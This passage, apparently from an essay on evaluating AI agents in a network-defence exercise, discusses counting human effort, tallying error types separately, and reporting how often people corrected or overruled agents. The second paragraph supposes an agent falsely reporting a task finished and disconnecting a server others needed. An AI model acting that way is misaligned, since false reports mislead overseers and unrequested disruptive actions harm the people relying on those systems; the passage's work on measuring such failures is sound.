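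The time taken should include all the work people did to make the agent useful. For example, a team might need five hours to do a task by hand, while an agent takes two hours and a person spends another hour checking its work. The agent then saves the team two hours per task. If it took eight hours to build, the team saves time overall only from the fifth task onward. Such an agent might be worthless in a five-day exercise but very useful to a unit that does the same task every week.

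Evaluations should count each type of error separately because some do much more harm than others. In the search for the intruder, an agent could overlook a compromised machine, flag a clean one, or disconnect a server that other people needed. It could also report that it had finished when it had not. A single accuracy score would count an unnecessary alert the same as cutting a hospital off from its records.

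The last item is the human corrections, which would also be the first real evidence about the oversight that OpenAI said the training emphasised. A useful report would include how often people stopped or changed an agent's action, how long that took and how experienced they were. It should also count the times a person overruled an agent that was right or approved an action that turned out to be harmful. Such mistakes are hard to identify on a real network, where nobody may ever learn what the intruder did, but the engineers in Tallinn could have checked each decision against their own records.
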